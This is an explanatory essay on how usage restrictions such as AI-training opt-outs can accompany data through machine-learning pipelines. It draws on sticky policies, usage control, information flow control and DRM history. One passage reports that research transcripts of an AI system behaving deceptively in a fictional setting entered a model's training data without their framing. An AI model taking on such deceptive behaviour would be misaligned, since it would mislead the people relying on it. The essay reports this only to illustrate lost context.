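# Making usage restrictions travel with data through machine learning training pipelines

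## What does it mean for a usage restriction to travel with data?

A usage restriction is a limit on what someone may do with data after obtaining it, such as "no AI training", "research only" or "delete after three years". Such limits are much older than machine learning. They are usually written in a licence, a contract or a privacy notice, and they work fairly well as long as the recipient knows where the data came from and can look up the terms.

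A publisher can attach a restriction to a web page, but the people who train a language model on its text rarely see the page. They work from text that others have copied, stripped of its layout, filtered and mixed with billions of other documents, often several times over. A restriction has travelled with the data if the last recipient can still find out that the restriction exists and which text it covers.

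Computer scientists were working on versions of this problem well before language models. A sticky policy is a machine-readable policy attached to data and meant to accompany every copy. Usage control is a broader idea that extends ordinary access control from who may open a file to what happens during and after use, including duties such as deletion. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue for something similar for AI in *On Durable Data Usage Policies across AI Model Supply Chain*. They argue that each dataset and model should have its own policy, that software should check the policy at every use, and that anything made from several inputs should receive a policy derived from the inputs' policies and the processing step. Policy propagation rules determine what a merged dataset or trained model inherits from its inputs. The paper is a short position statement, though, and the pipelines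 behind today's models mostly do not work this way.

### From web page to model

The training pipeline is everything between collecting the data and releasing the model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an openly documented language model, gives counts for many of the steps, so its pipeline is a convenient example.

The pipeline starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links and saves a copy of each page it finds. Many developers skip this step and download snapshots that Common Crawl, a non-profit, has published for years. The Olmo team used 104 of them, running to the end of 2024. Extraction software then pulls the readable text out of each saved page. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes another dataset built from Common Crawl, lists headers and footers among the noise to remove at this point, and many sites put their copyright notice in the footer.

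Automatic filters then remove spam, adult sites, pages that are too short or too repetitive and, for Olmo, pages that are not in English. This cut the collection from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates cut it to 9.7 billion. *CuraWeb* started with 184.9 billion documents and found only 41.4 billion distinct texts, so each text appeared between four and five times on average, because of repeated crawls of one page or copies on other sites. The Olmo software kept the document with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-identical documents. This rule is sensible for keeping text current, but it ignores which terms came with each copy.

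Curators then merge the web text with other collections. Olmo's mixture also includes academic PDFs, computer code, mathematical pages, Wikipedia and arXiv papers. The arXiv papers came from a dataset called Proof-Pile-2, and had been copied into it from another called RedPajama. A tokeniser splits the merged text into short fragments called tokens and replaces each with a number. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors. Fine-tuning continues this process on smaller, chosen sets of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions. The developer then publishes the weights or offers the model as a service. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them again.

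A publisher puts the original page online and states the terms for its use. A crawler operator decides what to fetch. Dataset curators decide which documents to keep and which metadata to keep with them, such as the page's address and crawl date. The model developer chooses datasets, then trains, fine-tunes and releases the model. An auditor, who may be a regulator, a court's expert or an outside researcher, later has to reconstruct what the others did.

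In practice these roles overlap. The Allen Institute relied on Common Crawl for ordinary web pages but collected PDFs with its own crawler, which obeyed robots.txt, the file that specifies which pages of a website crawlers should avoid. A publisher's restrictions can also be set by someone else. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million websites in five Central European country domains and traced each opt-out from AI training to whoever had written it. Default settings at website platforms and hosting companies accounted for 15% to 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country, so many of those site owners may never have considered the question.

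### Four kinds of restriction

The copyright opt-out is the usage restriction most in the news. European Union law lets anyone mine text and data they can lawfully access, unless the rightholder has reserved that use in machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. A typical reservation is a line in robots.txt that bars a named AI crawler from the whole site. Such signals are still uncommon on ordinary websites. Lawenda found them on 0.70% of the German sites and 3.82% of the Czech ones.

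A privacy purpose limit ties personal data to the reason someone collected it. *Developing an Operational Model for an Internet of Data Based Trusted Data Space for Vocational Education* (2026) gives the example of records that a recipient may use for only one recruitment project, with permission expiring when the project ends. The paper's scheme also has a template that allows model training but forbids displaying the source text, so training and display can be separate permissions.

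Licence terms attach to a work or a dataset. The most common awkward term is "non-commercial use only". *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, describes excluding all non-commercial, research-only and share-alike material (share-alike terms require derived works to keep the same licence). For composite medical and satellite-image collections, the team approved individual sources or records rather than relying on the licence of the whole collection.

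Safety exclusions keep data out of training because of what a model would learn from it. Test questions are an everyday example, since a model can't be usefully tested on questions it was trained on. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of a very small language model, describes a filter that rejected a training example if it shared 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark question and also overlapped heavily with it overall. The filter removed 23 examples in the final stage of data preparation.

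Hazardous biology is the more serious case. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, and the model did poorly at predictive tasks on human viruses. How much data to exclude is partly a matter of judgment. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filters for text on dual-use biology. The strictest removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase, and the most lenient removed 0.94%.

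The information a curator needs depends on the restriction. A curator can often recognise a test question or a virus genome from its content, even after every label has been removed. But a curator can't tell from a news article that its publisher opted out last March, or from a person's record that consent to use it ran out in June. Those restrictions require provenance, a record of where the item came from, under what terms, and what anyone has done to it since. For most kinds of restriction, provenance matters more than the content.

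The incentives also differ, because keeping test questions out of training protects a developer's own measurements, while honouring an opt-out means giving up material for someone else's benefit.

### Expressing, preserving, enforcing, proving

People who discuss these restrictions often conflate four separate tasks: stating the restriction, keeping it attached when the data is copied, making recipients obey it, and showing afterwards whether they did.

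The literature on usage control already separates some of them. *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (2022), a survey, treats writing policies separately from enforcing them. *Policy Patterns for Usage Control in Data Spaces* (2023) distinguishes preventive mechanisms, which block or delay a use that the policy forbids, from detective mechanisms, such as logs and audits, which supply evidence where blocking is impossible. The vocational-education scheme uses both, since its software checks every request against the provider's policy and providers can inspect the usage records. Preservation is a smaller worry there because the policy is part of the software layer that grants access to the data, whereas text scraped from the open web has no such layer.

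Much of the recent progress has been in how publishers express usage restrictions. In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a common opt-out signal, which Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, describes as a way for publishers to express a desire. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* uses similar language and calls the effort voluntary. OpenAI promises to implement the signal in the coming months. The signal helps publishers, who until now had to write a separate rule for each company's crawler. But it is stored in robots.txt on the publisher's own server, so a copy of the page on another site does not include it.

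A usage restriction can fail even when the owner states it clearly and the developer is willing to obey it, if a curator in between doesn't keep the field needed to apply it. This happened in the Apertus project. Suppose that a website owner opts out of AI training and that a photograph from the site ends up in a public image dataset. The Apertus developers have a list of domains to exclude, which they can apply if the dataset recorded the address of the page. Some datasets, however, recorded only the address of the server that hosts the image file, or just the name of an earlier dataset. For those, Xu and colleagues report, the team noted that opt-out filtering was "not technically available".

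Enforcing a restriction also does not prove that it held. *L20-Edu-135M* states that its filter does not prove zero contamination, and a reworded test question could well pass the filter.

Proof of what a model was trained on also doesn't establish that the training was allowed. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model so that an outsider can replay any of its 80,957 training steps on ordinary hardware and get bit-for-bit identical results. This is about as strong as evidence of training data gets. Yet the data came from four public collections that the paper describes as permissively licensed, and roughly 80% of it is web pages. The team restricted the code to permissively licensed files but describes no comparable check on individual web pages. If one of those pages belonged to a publisher who had refused AI training, the replay would only confirm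 that the model had trained on it.

Most developers fall far short of that standard. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) observes that current pipelines offer no principled way to determine what happened to each data point. The finished model does not supply this information either, because its parameters do not link back to the training data by default, as *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) notes.

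### Who is on the receiving end

Whether a usage restriction works depends heavily on who receives the data. A signal that is adequate for a developer who wants to comply may do nothing to stop one who doesn't. Much disagreement about opt-outs seems to come from people picturing different recipients.

A cooperative recipient looks for restrictions and accepts some loss of data to follow them. The Apertus developers are the clearest example. When a website changes its robots.txt, the change does not reach copies that crawlers made in earlier years. *Apertus* (2025) explains that the developers therefore applied the current rules retroactively, removing newly blocked sites from all of their 2013–2024 web data. Where no robots.txt file was available, they treated the content as usable. The handling of missing information can determine whether most of a dataset is kept. In MINT-1T, a large collection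 of web pages with images, excluding the domains known to have opted out removed about 2% of the data, while keeping only images from domains with an entry in the team's robots.txt database would have removed about 96%. Even a sincere developer may find the stricter approach impractical.

A careless recipient does not mean to break a restriction, but fails to check for one or loses the context that would have revealed it. Anthropic described such an accident in the 2025 system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Opus 4. The training data included about 150,000 transcripts from one of the company's own research papers, in which an AI system behaves deceptively in a fictional setting, but not the instructions that marked the setting as fiction. This context was lost even though the company was both publisher and developer, and so had every reason to preserve it. Staff discovered the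 problem when an early version of the model began to repeat details from the stories as if they were true. The company has since begun adding canary strings, unique markers that let a filter find and remove a document, to the transcripts it publishes.

An adversarial recipient knows about the restriction and works around it, for instance by deleting markers, falsifying records or secretly training on forbidden data. Such training is not hard to hide. Donaghy and colleagues point out that ordinary training never gives exactly the same result on different hardware, so even if a developer publishes the weights, the data and the full recipe, outsiders cannot rule out an undisclosed addition by repeating the run.

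Data usually passes through several recipients, and one recipient following a restriction does not make the next follow it. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses from its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues recount that some of their group, biosecurity researchers testing this safeguard, later fine-tuned the released model on sequences from viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting human viruses it had not seen and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. The exclusion did not stop anyone who had both the model's weights and the missing data.

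## How did earlier systems bind policies to data?

Computer scientists began working on ways to carry restrictions from one recipient to the next in the early 2000s, mostly for customer and patient records. In 2002 Karjoth, Schunter and Waidner proposed the original sticky policy, in which people's privacy preferences would accompany their data so that whoever held the data could apply them. Pearson and Casassa Mont point out in *Sticky Policies* (2011) that the proposal contained no strong method of attaching the policy to the data. Someone who copied a customer's record could leave the policy behind.

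### Locking the data until the recipient accepts the policy

Pearson and Casassa Mont, who worked at HP's research lab in Bristol, used encryption to close that gap. The recipient receives encrypted data and must ask an independent body, called a trust authority, for the key. A consumer organisation or a certification body could serve as the trust authority.

Their example is a patient record that passes from a hospital to a research institution and then to a research team. The patient wants only research teams to have the record, wants it deleted after three years, and wants a notification whenever someone passes it on. The exchange works as follows:

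1. The sender's software writes the three conditions as a machine-readable policy, generates a random key K, and encrypts the record with K.
2. The software computes a hash of the policy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. It joins K to the hash, encrypts the pair so that only the trust authority can open it, and signs the result with the user's private key (here, the patient's). The recipient gets the policy, this signed package and the encrypted record.
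3. The recipient, who can read the policy but not the record, forwards the policy and the signed package to the authority.
4. The authority checks the policy against the hash and the signature, and then checks the recipient. It may accept a signed promise to follow the policy, consult a blacklist, or ask for technical evidence about the recipient's computers.
5. If the checks succeed, the authority logs the promises and sends K and the hash, encrypted so that only this recipient can open them. The recipient compares the hash with the policy and decrypts the record.

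The package in step 2 is mainly what binds the policy to the record. The paper writes it as Enc(PubTA, K‖h(Policy)), which means K and the policy's hash, encrypted with the authority's public key. If a recipient changed "three years" to "thirty years", the policy would no longer match the hash. The recipient couldn't make a new package for the laxer policy either, because that would require knowing K. Throwing the policy away would leave an encrypted record that nobody can read.

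In one variant of the scheme, the sender encrypts the name and address under one key and the medical results under another, so that a team can read the results without learning the patient's identity. In another, the sender splits K among several authorities so that, for example, any three out of five can rebuild it. When the research institution passes the record on to the research team, the institution repeats the same steps and may add its own conditions to the patient's.

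The authority can't enforce the patient's three conditions equally well. It can check that a recipient is a research team before releasing anything, and it can trigger a notification whenever a new recipient asks for the key. For deletion, it can refuse requests that arrive after three years, but a team that asked in the first year already has a readable copy. The authority can only rely on the team's promise to delete that copy. Pearson and Casassa Mont acknowledge that after decryption "the binding is broken".

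The scheme came out of EnCoRe, a British research project on consent that also addressed what happens when people change their minds about how their data may be used. EnCoRe's software kept a register of which organisations had received a person's data and sent them updated preferences in batches. A website owner who edits robots.txt has no such register of who already holds the site's data.

### Rules that apply during use

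The trust authority makes one decision, at the moment when someone asks for the key. Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), wanted a way to write rules that continue to apply afterwards. In their model, a subject (a person, or a program acting for one) wants to exercise a right, such as reading or printing, on an object, such as a file. The letters A, B and C stand for three kinds of test:

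- Authorisations compare attributes of the subject and the object, for example a reader's security clearance and a document's classification.
- Obligations (the B is from the middle of the word) are things that someone has to do, such as accepting a licence agreement.
- Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or the location of the device.

The system can run each test before the use starts, while it continues, or both. Use can also change the attributes that authorisations depend on. When a customer with prepaid credit opens an e-book, the system subtracts the price and uses the lower balance in its next decision. In another of the paper's examples, a service allows ten simultaneous users. When an eleventh arrives, the system lets them in and disconnects whoever started first.

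A "no AI training" rule is short in these terms. Suppose that every document has an attribute, aiTraining, which its publisher sets to yes or no. For a subject s and a document o, the rule is:

allowed(s, o, train) ⇒ aiTraining(o) = yes

stopped(s, o, train) ⇐ aiTraining(o) = no

The first line means that s may train on o only if the publisher permits it. The arrow points away from "allowed" because the publisher's permission is necessary but may not be sufficient. Another rule could also require a fee. The second line ends a use already under way if the publisher changes the setting to no, a change that a single check at the start would not catch.

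Writing the rule is easier than enforcing it, and Park and Sandhu deliberately leave enforcement out of the model. A working system would need a trustworthy source for the value of aiTraining. It would also need a reference monitor, a program that intercepts every attempted use, on the computers of the company doing the training. The monitor would have to distinguish training from other uses. An operating system can record that a program has read a file, but the read looks much the same whether the program is building a search index or training a model.

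"Delete after three years" fits the model less well, because obligations in the core model must come before or during a use. Park and Sandhu call duties that fall due later "global obligations" and leave them outside the core model. A policy author could instead write a condition that today's date is before the expiry date, which would block later uses but wouldn't delete the data.

The meaning of "obligation" varies across the literature. Alexander Pretschner and colleagues, another influential group, use it only for what must happen after access and call the earlier requirements "provisions", as the survey *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* explains. Two papers that both describe support for obligations may therefore be describing quite different features.

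### Following data from one machine to the next

Pretschner's group worked on distributed usage control, which tries to enforce usage rules on every machine the data reaches. Kelbert and Pretschner (2013), in *Data Usage Control Enforcement in Distributed Systems*, imagine a company whose chief executive forbids business reports from leaving the finance department. In their example, every company computer runs software that tracks where the reports go.

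The tracker distinguishes data from containers. A report is data, while files, network connections and the working memory of a running program are containers. The tracker keeps a table of which data each container might hold. When a program opens the report, the tracker adds the report to the entry for that program's memory. If the program then tries to send something to another computer, the tracker pauses the transmission, identifies the incoming data to its counterpart on the other machine, and sends the policies. It resumes the transmission once the other machine starts enforcing them. All of this happens in the operating system, so word processors and browsers need no changes.

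The tracker treats everything the program sends as if it could contain anything the program has read, without inspecting the content. It therefore catches excerpts and reformatted copies as well as exact duplicates, but it also attaches policies to output that contains nothing from the report.

The slowdown was large for small files. Sending 100 kilobytes by FTP, a standard file transfer protocol, took 17 milliseconds without the system and up to 240 with it. For 128 megabytes, the time rose from 11.5 seconds to 13.1 in the best case and 19.0 in the worst. The slowdown might therefore be tolerable for training data, which usually moves in large archives.

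The security assumptions are a bigger problem. Users must not have administrator rights, because administrators can switch off the tracker. The company must also block or control USB sticks, Bluetooth and any network protocol that the tracker doesn't cover. A dishonest recipient could run a fake version of the software that accepts the policies but ignores them, and the honest sender would hand over the data. Kelbert and Pretschner wrote that certificates would not prevent this but would help establish who was liable. They expected such systems to succeed in closed or nearly closed environments, but were unsure whether they could ever work in open ones.

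Information flow control is an older approach with a similar aim. Dorothy Denning proposed in 1976 that a computer should let information move only to places with an equal or higher security class, as with "secret" and "top secret" files. In 1997 Andrew Myers replaced the single ranking of classes with sets of tags that each application can define. *CamFlow* (Pasquier, Singh and colleagues, 2015) is a version for cloud computing, built as an add-on to the Linux operating system.

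In CamFlow, running programs have labels as well as files. Each has a secrecy label S and an integrity label I, and both labels are sets of tags. Data may flow from A to B only if

S(A) ⊆ S(B) and I(B) ⊆ I(A).

The first half means B must have all of A's secrecy tags. If readings from Bob's heart monitor have the tags "medical" and "bob", only a program with both tags can receive them, and that program can't write to an untagged file. The second half means A must have every integrity tag that B requires. A hospital service can use this to accept readings only from devices the hospital issued.

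Some data must eventually be released, so certain programs have the privilege of changing labels. In one example from the paper, a hospital wants to release records for research. One program selects the records of patients who have agreed and adds the tag "consent". An anonymiser accepts only records with that tag, removes the identifying details, and replaces the secrecy tag "personal" with "research". Programs that lower secrecy are called declassifiers.

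An administrator could use the same mechanism to forbid AI training. The administrator would add a "no-training" tag to the secrecy label of the restricted documents and withhold the tag from the training program, so the operating system would refuse to let the program read them. A program that extracts or filters the text would need the tag to open the documents, so its output would have the tag too, and the training program couldn't read that output either.

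Pasquier and colleagues compare their system, CamFlow, with sticky policies. Sticky policies can express more, but they depend on a lot of software working correctly, and systems tend to enforce them only when data passes from one organisation to another. CamFlow checks every exchange between programs, which added a few percent to the time taken by the measured operations. The data owner doesn't have to trust the applications, but does have to trust the cloud provider that runs the operating system. That requires considerable trust, because Pasquier and colleagues assume that the rest of the operating system's core is sound, and they do not address attackers with direct access to the hardware or covert channels, such as signalling through the timing of operations.

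### Machine-readable contracts and data spaces

Companies that exchange data also need a common language for their terms. Many projects use the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a World Wide Web Consortium standard. An ODRL policy identifies the data and the parties, and lists permissions, prohibitions and duties. Each can have constraints, such as a date or place. A sample policy in *Policy Patterns for Usage Control in Data Spaces* lets a company read up to 1,024 mebibytes of a file, and requires the company to anonymise the file and to delete it before a set date.

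ODRL describes terms and leaves enforcement to other software, which can prevent violations of some terms but only detect violations of others. The same paper sorts 22 common kinds of rule this way, with 11 in each group. The first group consists mostly of limits that apply while the provider is still serving the data, such as opening hours, the number of downloads and payment. The second group includes the rules that matter most for training data, which are purpose limits, deletion, anonymisation and the duty to attach a policy when passing the data on.

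ODRL's main industrial use is in data spaces, where organisations, such as a carmaker and its suppliers, share data under common rules through software called connectors. The International Data Spaces Association, which grew out of an initiative of Germany's Fraunhofer Society in 2015, publishes the best-known design. Turkmayali (2023) explains in *Data usage control* that members can fill in templates such as "only for research" or "use, then delete" instead of writing ODRL themselves. The two connectors then negotiate a contract before any data moves. NATO has adopted a similar principle for its own data spaces, where the recipient must fully accept the owner's policy to use the data.

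The International Data Spaces Association's *Usage Control*, a chapter from an earlier edition of the design, includes sticky policies with encryption, much as in the HP scheme. But it warns that usage control gives guarantees only "if applied on highly trusted platforms". It adds that data theft by malicious partners is "almost impossible to prevent" as long as administrators have access to the machine. In this account, usage control can only build on trust that already exists between the partners.

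That chapter still expected technical enforcement to replace more and more of the work of contracts and company rules. The current edition, *Reference Architecture Model* (Steinbuss, Chulani and colleagues, 2026), is more modest and describes enforcement as a shared responsibility. The common software evaluates policies while the parties find each other, negotiate and arrange the transfer. The recipient's own systems, which the design leaves out of scope, govern how the data is then used, and compliance there may be technical or purely contractual. *Reference Architecture Model* presents this as the way to let data spaces grow without taking control of members' computers. It also replaces the central clearing house, which logged transactions, with an "observer" role that a participant or an authorised outsider can fill. Observers check, for example, whether a contract was concluded and whether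 a transfer took place, but do not inspect the data.

After more than twenty years of development, the standards work well for writing terms down and getting a recipient to accept them, but data providers must still mostly trust the recipient to comply.

### Once the recipient can read the data

In the HP scheme, encryption enforces the policy only until the authority releases K, although the name "sticky policy" suggests that the policy controls the data for as long as the data exists. Once K is released, enforcement depends on the recipient keeping its promise or on somebody else controlling the recipient's machine.

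When the recipient is an employee with a company laptop, someone else can control the machine. An AI developer, however, has its own administrators, writes its own software for loading data, and may own the data centre. CamFlow suggests a partial solution, in which a cloud provider could enforce rules on developers who rent its computers. This doesn't help when the developer is its own provider.

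The alternative is remote attestation, in which the recipient's hardware signs a statement about which program it is running. Pearson and Casassa Mont mention this option, and *Trustworthy Distributed Usage Control Enforcement in Heterogeneous Trusted Computing Environments* develops protocols for it. If the authority released K only to an approved program inside protected hardware, the recipient's administrators might never see the readable data.

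Protecting the original record doesn't by itself restrict what people make from it. Suppose the research team decrypts the patient's record, computes averages over 500 patients, writes a summary of unusual cases and fine-tunes a model on all of this data. The results are new files that aren't encrypted with K, and the signed package refers only to the original record. The team could delete the record after three years, as promised, and still have the summary and the model.

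Park and Sandhu treat anything created by using an object as an object in its own right, which needs its own rules. Their example is the log file that a music player creates when someone plays a song. A trained model would seem to qualify as well, but the principle doesn't determine which rules it should have.

A training program reads everything in the dataset, so a data-flow tracker would assume that the weights may contain all of it. If the policies cover derived data, a single "research only" page among billions would make the whole model research-only. Information flow control has the same result unless a declassifier removes the tags. For patient records, the declassifier can be an anonymisation procedure that a health service has approved. It is much less clear what a program should check before it removes the training data's restrictions from a model's weights. A workable system would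 need subtler rules for combining restrictions.

Defenders of these schemes can reasonably reply that they never promised to make misuse impossible. Pearson and Casassa Mont present the authority's log as evidence for an investigation after a policy violation. A team that signed a promise to delete a record can't later claim that it didn't know about the time limit. CamFlow's logs can go further because the operating system records each attempted flow of data, including those it refuses, so the evidence doesn't depend on what the application reports. Similarly, most contracts don't physically prevent a breach, but they make clear who is responsible and what was agreed.

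This reply is strong for the patient record because the recipients are few and identifiable, they have reputations and funding to lose, and the hospital can refuse to deal with them again. It also addresses careless recipients, who can't open the data without first receiving the terms.

But accountability depends on somebody discovering the breach. Pasquier and colleagues note that blacklists work only after someone has noticed a violation and told the authority. The authority's log shows who received K, but if three teams received it, a stray copy of the record could have come from any of them. The log also doesn't show what a team did with the record after decrypting it, such as whether it trained a model.

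The reply is weaker still for the open web, where publishers send articles in readable form to anyone who requests them. A crawler needs no key and signs no promise that could be logged. To use the HP scheme, publishers would have to encrypt their pages and make every reader ask for a key, but most put pages online so that people can read them without asking. The scheme could suit a news archive that a publisher licenses to an AI company, or a medical dataset with an application form.

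## Why did digital rights management fail, and which lessons apply to training data?

Film studios, record labels and software companies face a harder version of the hospital's problem because they sell to millions of strangers. Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that tries to control what buyers do with copies of films, music, books or software. A DRM licence might let a customer play a song on three devices or use a program for one hour. Companies have tried DRM on a very large scale, with customers who had little reason to cooperate, so the results are well documented.

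Ordinary encryption protects a message between two people who both want to keep a third person out, but with DRM, the person who has to see the film is also the person who might copy it. A DVD player must therefore contain everything needed to unlock the disc, and the buyer can study the player at home for as long as they like. Manufacturers can make the key harder to extract by hiding it in tangled software or a sealed chip, but the film still has to appear on a screen, where the buyer can record it.

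### One leaked copy is enough

In 2002 four Microsoft employees worked out what follows from this. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used the word "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. (The word now usually means hidden websites.) They made three assumptions:

1. Some of the people who receive a widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy.
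2. People will copy works if they can and if the works interest them.
3. Fast connections link these people to each other.

The first assumption implies that every protection system will leak popular works, because someone skilled will defeat the protection or someone will copy the work before it is protected. The other two assumptions imply that the leaked copy will then reach everybody else. Most people could never break a DRM system, but they don't have to, because they can download that copy.

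Biddle and colleagues also distinguished between weak and strong designs. In a weak design, what people learn from breaking one player lets them break all the others, and they can share that knowledge just as they share films. In a strong design, each player has to be broken separately. Most commercial systems of the time were weak. Even a strong design only reduces the number of leaks, though, and one leak is enough for copies of a popular film to spread.

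DRM can still be useful under this argument. Biddle and colleagues thought even weak DRM would be highly effective if people could share only within small, isolated groups of friends, because each group would need its own expert to break the protection. But if copies spread instantly to everyone who wanted them, even sophisticated DRM would be ineffective. Real networks are somewhere in between, so copyright owners could also try to slow the spread.

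Copyright owners had some success against online music sharing when there was a central operator to sue. Universities and companies hosted many of the early websites for music files, and most of those sites disappeared soon after the copyright owners sent legal threats. Napster, a file-sharing service that started in 1999, left the files on its users' own computers but kept a central index of them. Courts ordered Napster to police the index, and it lost users as the choice of music shrank.

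### DVDs, compact discs and downloads

DVDs used an encryption system called CSS. In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a program that removed it. The code spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although US anti-circumvention law in principle made developing such tools a crime. Biddle and colleagues treat CSS as the standard example of a system that someone has to break only once. They add that the break came very soon after better compression, larger disks and faster connections had made films practical to share. Earlier DRM systems lasted for months or years, but they protected little that anyone wanted, and the same material was usually available elsewhere without protection.

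DVDs still sold extremely well. In 2002 a film was a very large download, and renting one legally cost a few dollars. CSS failed to keep films off the internet, but the studios could make money anyway.

Sony BMG's attempt to protect music CDs went much worse. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of SONY BMG MUSIC ENTERTAINMENT* (2007), the company and a predecessor sold about 17 million discs with one of two copy-protection programs, XCP or MediaMax. Customers had to install the software before they could play a disc on a Windows computer. They could then make only three copies and couldn't transfer the songs directly to an iPod. XCP hid itself from Windows, and malicious programs could use the same concealment to hide from security software.

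On 31 October 2005 the security researcher Mark Russinovich wrote on his blog that he had found the hidden software on one of his own computers. Two Princeton computer scientists then studied both programs in detail, and their paper, *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* (Halderman and Felten, 2006), is still a good case study of DRM and its incentives. Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs and issued uninstallers for both programs, but Halderman and Felten discovered that the uninstallers opened serious security holes of their own. Customers filed class actions. The company agreed to pay $750,000 in penalties and costs in California, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG*. In January 2007 it also settled with the FTC, without admitting a violation. The FTC settlement required it to exchange discs and pay customers up to $150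 each for damage to their computers.

The software could never have kept the music off file-sharing networks. Halderman and Felten observe that every commercially valuable song was there by the time it was released. In their view, the label's realistic aim was to slow down copying between friends, and perhaps to charge extra for uses such as putting a song on an iPod. They add that the software came from start-ups, which had little reputation to lose and so were more willing to take security risks than the label whose name was on the disc.

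People who bought the CDs got restricted music and a less secure computer, while people who downloaded the same album illegally got neither the restrictions nor this security hole. Biddle and colleagues had warned three years earlier that stronger protection can drive paying customers away, because it makes a song less useful than a pirated copy, so a shop will probably earn more by selling unprotected files.

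Apple's iTunes store tested that prediction. The four big record companies had required Apple to sell their songs with DRM. In *Thoughts on Music*, an open letter posted on Apple's website in February 2007, Jobs (2007) responded to calls for Apple to open its DRM system to other companies. He refused, arguing that licensing the system would mean telling its secrets to many people in many companies, and that such secrets always leak. MacRumors' *Steve Jobs 'Thoughts on Music'* (2007) quotes this passage and his offer to sell only DRM-free music if the record companies would allow it. Jobs also wrote that DRM systems "haven't worked, and may never work, to halt music piracy" (quoted in Fortune, 2014).

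Jobs had an obvious interest in the outcome, since the alternative was to share Apple's system with competitors. But EMI agreed to DRM-free sales that April, and by 2009 iTunes was selling music from all four companies without DRM. The labels gave up little, because they had been selling most of the same songs on unprotected CDs all along.

### Streaming

Streaming services such as Spotify and Netflix mostly sell access instead of copies, and their servers send each song or film on request. The provider can therefore refuse a request, limit how many people use one account, withdraw a title or cut off someone who stops paying. Usage control handles these kinds of restriction well because the provider is involved each time somebody uses the work.

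Streaming services still encrypt their films, but this has not stopped pirated copies from circulating. Biddle and colleagues had already described the same limitation in cable and satellite television, where customers couldn't watch channels they hadn't paid for but could do nearly anything with the ones they had. A video-capture card costing about $100 was enough to record a programme and share it. I suspect most subscribers would agree that piracy became more trouble than it was worth once streaming arrived.

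 That fits their advice to the industry, which was to compete with piracy on convenience and price rather than on security.

Data owners can only partly adopt the streaming model. People stream one film at a time, but a training program has to read the whole catalogue, so the developer normally ends up with a complete copy (unless the training runs on secure hardware that the developer can't inspect). Streaming is a closer match for AI products that fetch an article when a user asks about it, because the publisher can count, charge for or refuse each request.

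### How the number of recipients matters

A short calculation shows why mass-market DRM was in such a difficult position. Suppose that n people receive a protected work, and that each has the same probability p of leaking it, independently of the others. The probability that nobody leaks it is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose each recipient independently has a probability p of one in 10,000 of causing a leak. The probability of at least one leak is about 0.1% with 10 recipients, 50% with roughly 7,000, and 99.995% with 100,000. To reduce the risk for 100,000 recipients to 0.1%, the seller would need to lower p to about one in 100 million. Making the DRM system ten times harder to break, which would lower p to one in 100,000, would still leave about a 63% chance of a leak among 100,000 recipients.

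The value of p here is invented, and p may differ between film buyers and AI developers. Most film buyers have neither the skill nor much reason to break the protection. A developer has skilled engineers and may badly want the data, but it is also bound by a contract and has more to lose. If p were 0.1 for each of ten developers, the probability of at least one breach would be about 65%.

Violations are also probably not independent of each other. Once one person finds a way to break a DRM system, others can use it, and a developer that sees a competitor gain from forbidden data may be tempted to do the same.

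A breach also has different consequences for training data than for films. Once a film has leaked, anyone can download it. If one of ten developers trains on an archive in violation of the licence, the other nine don't automatically get a free copy, so the publisher can keep selling to them.

### Are AI developers like film buyers?

The comparison with DRM is weak for a dataset with few recipients. Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to works that reach thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and explicitly left out military, industrial and personal secrets. A medical dataset that ten approved companies can use is much more like an industrial secret than a DVD.

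Large AI developers are also easy to find and sue. In June 2025 the University of Cambridge reported that the photo agency Getty Images was fighting the image-model developer Stability AI in London's High Court, and that Disney and Universal had just sued another, Midjourney. Biddle and colleagues thought companies were much easier to deal with than private individuals. They wrote that file-sharing computers inside corporations were "typically easily removed", and that goods sold to corporations were less threatened because corporations mostly try to obey the law.

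The reason they gave applies less well to training data. Individual employees had often set up those computers without their managers' knowledge, so a letter to the managers was enough to end the matter. When a company trains a model on scraped pages, its managers have usually approved it and its lawyers may believe it is legal, so a letter from a publisher starts a dispute.

Training is also harder to observe than file sharing. People who offered songs to strangers had to reveal their computers' addresses, and every legal attack described in the 2002 paper relies on that. According to the paper, it is hard to imagine how anyone could detect or prosecute people who shared only with friends over encrypted connections. Similarly, when a developer copies a dataset into its own data centre, outsiders know the developer's name and address but can't see which files it used.

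Publishers of public web pages have even less technical protection than film studios had with DRM. DVDs came with copy protection, but a news site sends readable text to every visitor, and crawlers have been storing copies for years, so it is too late to prevent a first leak. Developers also have more control over their training machines than film buyers have over their DVD players. A restriction on a public page can express the publisher's wishes, but it can't physically keep the text from developers.

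The history of DRM is therefore strong evidence against trying to lock up public pages, but much weaker evidence against restricting datasets that a few known companies license.

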